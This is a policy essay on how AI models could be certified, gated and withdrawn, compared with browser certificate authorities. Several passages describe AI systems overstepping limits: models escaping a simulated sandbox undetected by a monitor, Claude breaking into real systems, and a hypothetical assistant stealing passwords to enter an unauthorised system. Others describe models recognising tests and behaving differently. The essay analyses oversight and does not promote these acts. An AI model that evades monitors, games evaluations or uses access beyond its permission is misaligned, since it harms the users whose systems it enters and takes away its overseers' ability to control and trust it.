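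凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, also describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Monitoring therefore still works, but a certifier cannot rely on it to catch whatever the tests missed.

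### Writing the rules and choosing the certifiers

If models learn to recognise tests, the tests have to change often, and legislators and standards bodies are poorly suited to updating them. A law could state what a developer must demonstrate and to whom, and leave a technical body to publish the current test methods and retire those that models have learned to recognise.

Companies should have a say in these rules because they know things that outsiders don't, but that doesn't justify giving them a vote. CAs used their votes in the CA/Browser Forum to block shorter certificate lifetimes until Apple imposed the limit alone. Apple could do that because it was not a CA and controlled the CAs' access to iPhone users, whereas a forum of AI developers would have no member in that position.

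AI developers are a poor choice to decide who can certify AI systems, because a consortium of them would be choosing who inspected its own members. Mozilla did not have this conflict when it rejected WoSign's auditor, since the auditor inspected other companies. States do not have it either, and the AI Act lets them object to one another's choices of certifier.

### Who could refuse an uncertified model

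Browsers enforce the web's rules because they sit between the website and the visitor and check every connection. AI has several possible gatekeepers, but none is placed to check every interaction between a system and its users.

Cloud companies come closest to the browsers' role for the most powerful models, since many business customers reach those models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They are technically able to refuse a model, but they also have large stakes in AI developers or build competing models. Reuters (2025) reported that 11 consumers had sued Microsoft, accusing it of exploiting its cloud agreement with OpenAI while preparing rival products. The alleged restraint eased when OpenAI began buying computing power from Google. A developer that Microsoft turned away for lack of a certificate could make a similar claim, whether or not this one has merit.

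App stores also resemble browsers because Apple and Google already review each app and can remove it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek to both companies as unlawful, because it sent users' data to China, and left them to decide whether to remove it. The stores' neutrality is also in dispute. That August, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its App Store rankings (Fortune, 2025). A store's refusal to carry a chatbot would not affect people who use it on a website or companies that connect to the model directly.

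Insurers have so far mostly avoided assessing AI models. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI claims from business liability policies, however carefully the model was tested. An insurer that covered only certified models would give developers a reason to seek certificates, as AIUC hopes to do for agents.

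Public buyers have the best record of insisting on certificates. US federal agencies normally require cloud services to hold a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, and accredited private assessors do much of the checking. A government could likewise require certificates for the AI models it buys, without a new law for the whole market. But governments can also use their buying power for other purposes. In 2026, US agencies began phasing out Claude during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use and had little to do with whether the model was safe to buy.

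Developers also decide for themselves whether to release a model. In September 2026, Google said that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision was cautious, but Google could reverse it without asking anyone.

### What competition law allows

Each browser maker publishes its own policy and decides for itself whether to distrust a certificate authority. This has legal advantages, because US competition law restricts agreements between rivals much more than decisions a company makes alone.

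On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to cooperate on slowing its progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. Less than a week later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them over what they called an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down for safety, but object to rivals that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

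A court may decide that public expressions of support are not an agreement. A pact among cloud companies to refuse uncertified models would be much easier to challenge in court, because the companies would clearly have agreed and each excluded developer could sue.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. In 1988 it ruled against a steel conduit maker that, with its allies, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

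Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption in Congress. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. The Trump administration later called the bid "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors.

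Most specialists also seem to oppose an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Virtually none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the competition agencies, such as letters assessing a particular plan in advance. One warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because it would encourage regulators to excuse other restraints for other good causes. The Chamber invited these experts, and their answers are informed opinions that a court could reject.

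Antitrust law probably leaves room for a modest industry scheme. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A consortium could publish a common standard and pay for research on tests. Each cloud company, insurer or app store would then decide separately whether to require a certificate, as browser makers do with the Baseline Requirements. The drawback is that a developer rejected by one company might find another that accepts it.

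### What states do with the power to remove

The Spanish supervisor looked slow to act on Camerfirma, while the US government acted much faster on Claude Fable 5. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* recounts.

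The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate approval.

The order was quicker than most browser removals, but it gave the developer less protection than a CA gets. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, describes the order as a letter to one company with no published regulation behind it. Anthropic had no policy to read in advance and no public discussion in which to respond, and American export law exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review. Most of the procedures that slow supervisors down, such as giving reasons and allowing time for repairs, also protect companies from arbitrary decisions. A state probably needs both a quick procedure and a careful one, with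 quick decisions expiring unless the careful procedure confirms them.

Amazon's part in the case was also awkward because the company is among Anthropic's biggest investors, as Masnick (2026) points out, and develops its own models. It may have reported the flaw for entirely good reasons, but a state that relies on companies for technical warnings has to consider their other interests.

The companies also propose the rules. In October, Anthropic wrote to California's governor recommending new powers for the state, and it has circulated a draft federal bill. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter supports outside auditors, risk reports every six months and court orders against dangerous models. These measures would restrict Anthropic, but a company that helps design the test it will face has an obvious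 interest in one it can pass.

Government testers may have interests of their own. AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, which helps it judge whether a model could assist hackers. The same results could interest people whose job is to break into foreign computers. A developer in another country might reasonably hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, especially if every government asked for it.

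Other governments can copy the American order as easily as they could have copied the 2023 draft of Article 45. A state with a leading AI developer on its territory could cut off foreigners by letter and cite Washington's example. Customers abroad would lose access, much as Russian websites lost their certificates in 2022.

### Why independent bodies need someone behind them

Independent evaluators can uncover problems just by asking to see the evidence. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it began collecting transcripts for METR, and might have missed it without METR's request. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity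 incidents* (2026).

That request depended on Anthropic's consent. In October, METR reviewed another part of the company's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of that report and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a veto may still make a reviewer more cautious. The reviewers expect better terms in future.

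Anthropic's proposals to California would reduce this dependence. Outside auditors would work inside the leading developers, and the companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly, an arrangement similar to the one used in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Evaluators would report serious risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI also supports auditors inside the companies but, according to Stanciuc's report, does not support court orders against risky models.

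Under this plan, evaluators would have a secure income and a legal right to on-site access. They would still need the attorney general to act on what they found. An elected attorney general might hesitate to act against a major employer, or be too eager to do so before an election. A duty to publish the evaluators' warnings, with sensitive details removed, would at least show when the attorney general had not acted.

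### A certified model turns out to be dangerous

Suppose a developer sells a certified model as an office assistant through three cloud companies. Two months after release, a customer's security staff notice that the assistant has collected passwords from shared files and used one to enter a system it had no permission to open. It never did this in the certifier's tests.

If a state runs the scheme, the customer can report the incident to an authority with the power to demand the developer's logs. Officials can then find out whether the assistant has done the same thing elsewhere, although they may need weeks to read the evidence. A procedure like the AI Act's would first give the developer up to 15 working days to correct the fault, while an order like the one against Fable 5 would take effect the same day. The developer could challenge a reasoned decision in court, but its model might stay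 off the market until the case ended.

Under an industry scheme, the customer would probably call its cloud company, which could suspend the model within hours and check its own service for similar behaviour. The other two cloud companies would each have to decide whether to suspend it too. If one kept selling the model, customers could move there, and the developer would have less pressure to fix it. The developer could complain to the company that suspended the model or sue it for breach of contract. If that company sold a rival assistant, the developer would have good reason to question its motives.

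If a certified model failed, an independent certifier would be the most likely to work out what went wrong and why its tests had missed the problem. It would need logs that the developer might refuse to share. It could withdraw the certificate and publish a warning at once, but the developer could keep selling the model unless a law, an insurer or customers' contracts required a certificate. If the developer disputed the finding, another laboratory could repeat the test, but the model might recognise the test and behave differently.

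Combining the three would cover most of these gaps. A cloud company could suspend the model on its own judgement while the technical body investigated. A public authority would then have to confirm or end the suspension by a fixed date, subject to appeal in court. Article 45a gives browser makers a similar right to act first, but sets no deadline for the supervisor.

Even under this arrangement, no one could recall a model that the developer had published for anyone to download. Browser makers can reach nearly all their users with an update, but a customer can keep running a downloaded model without anyone's permission and may already have passed on copies.
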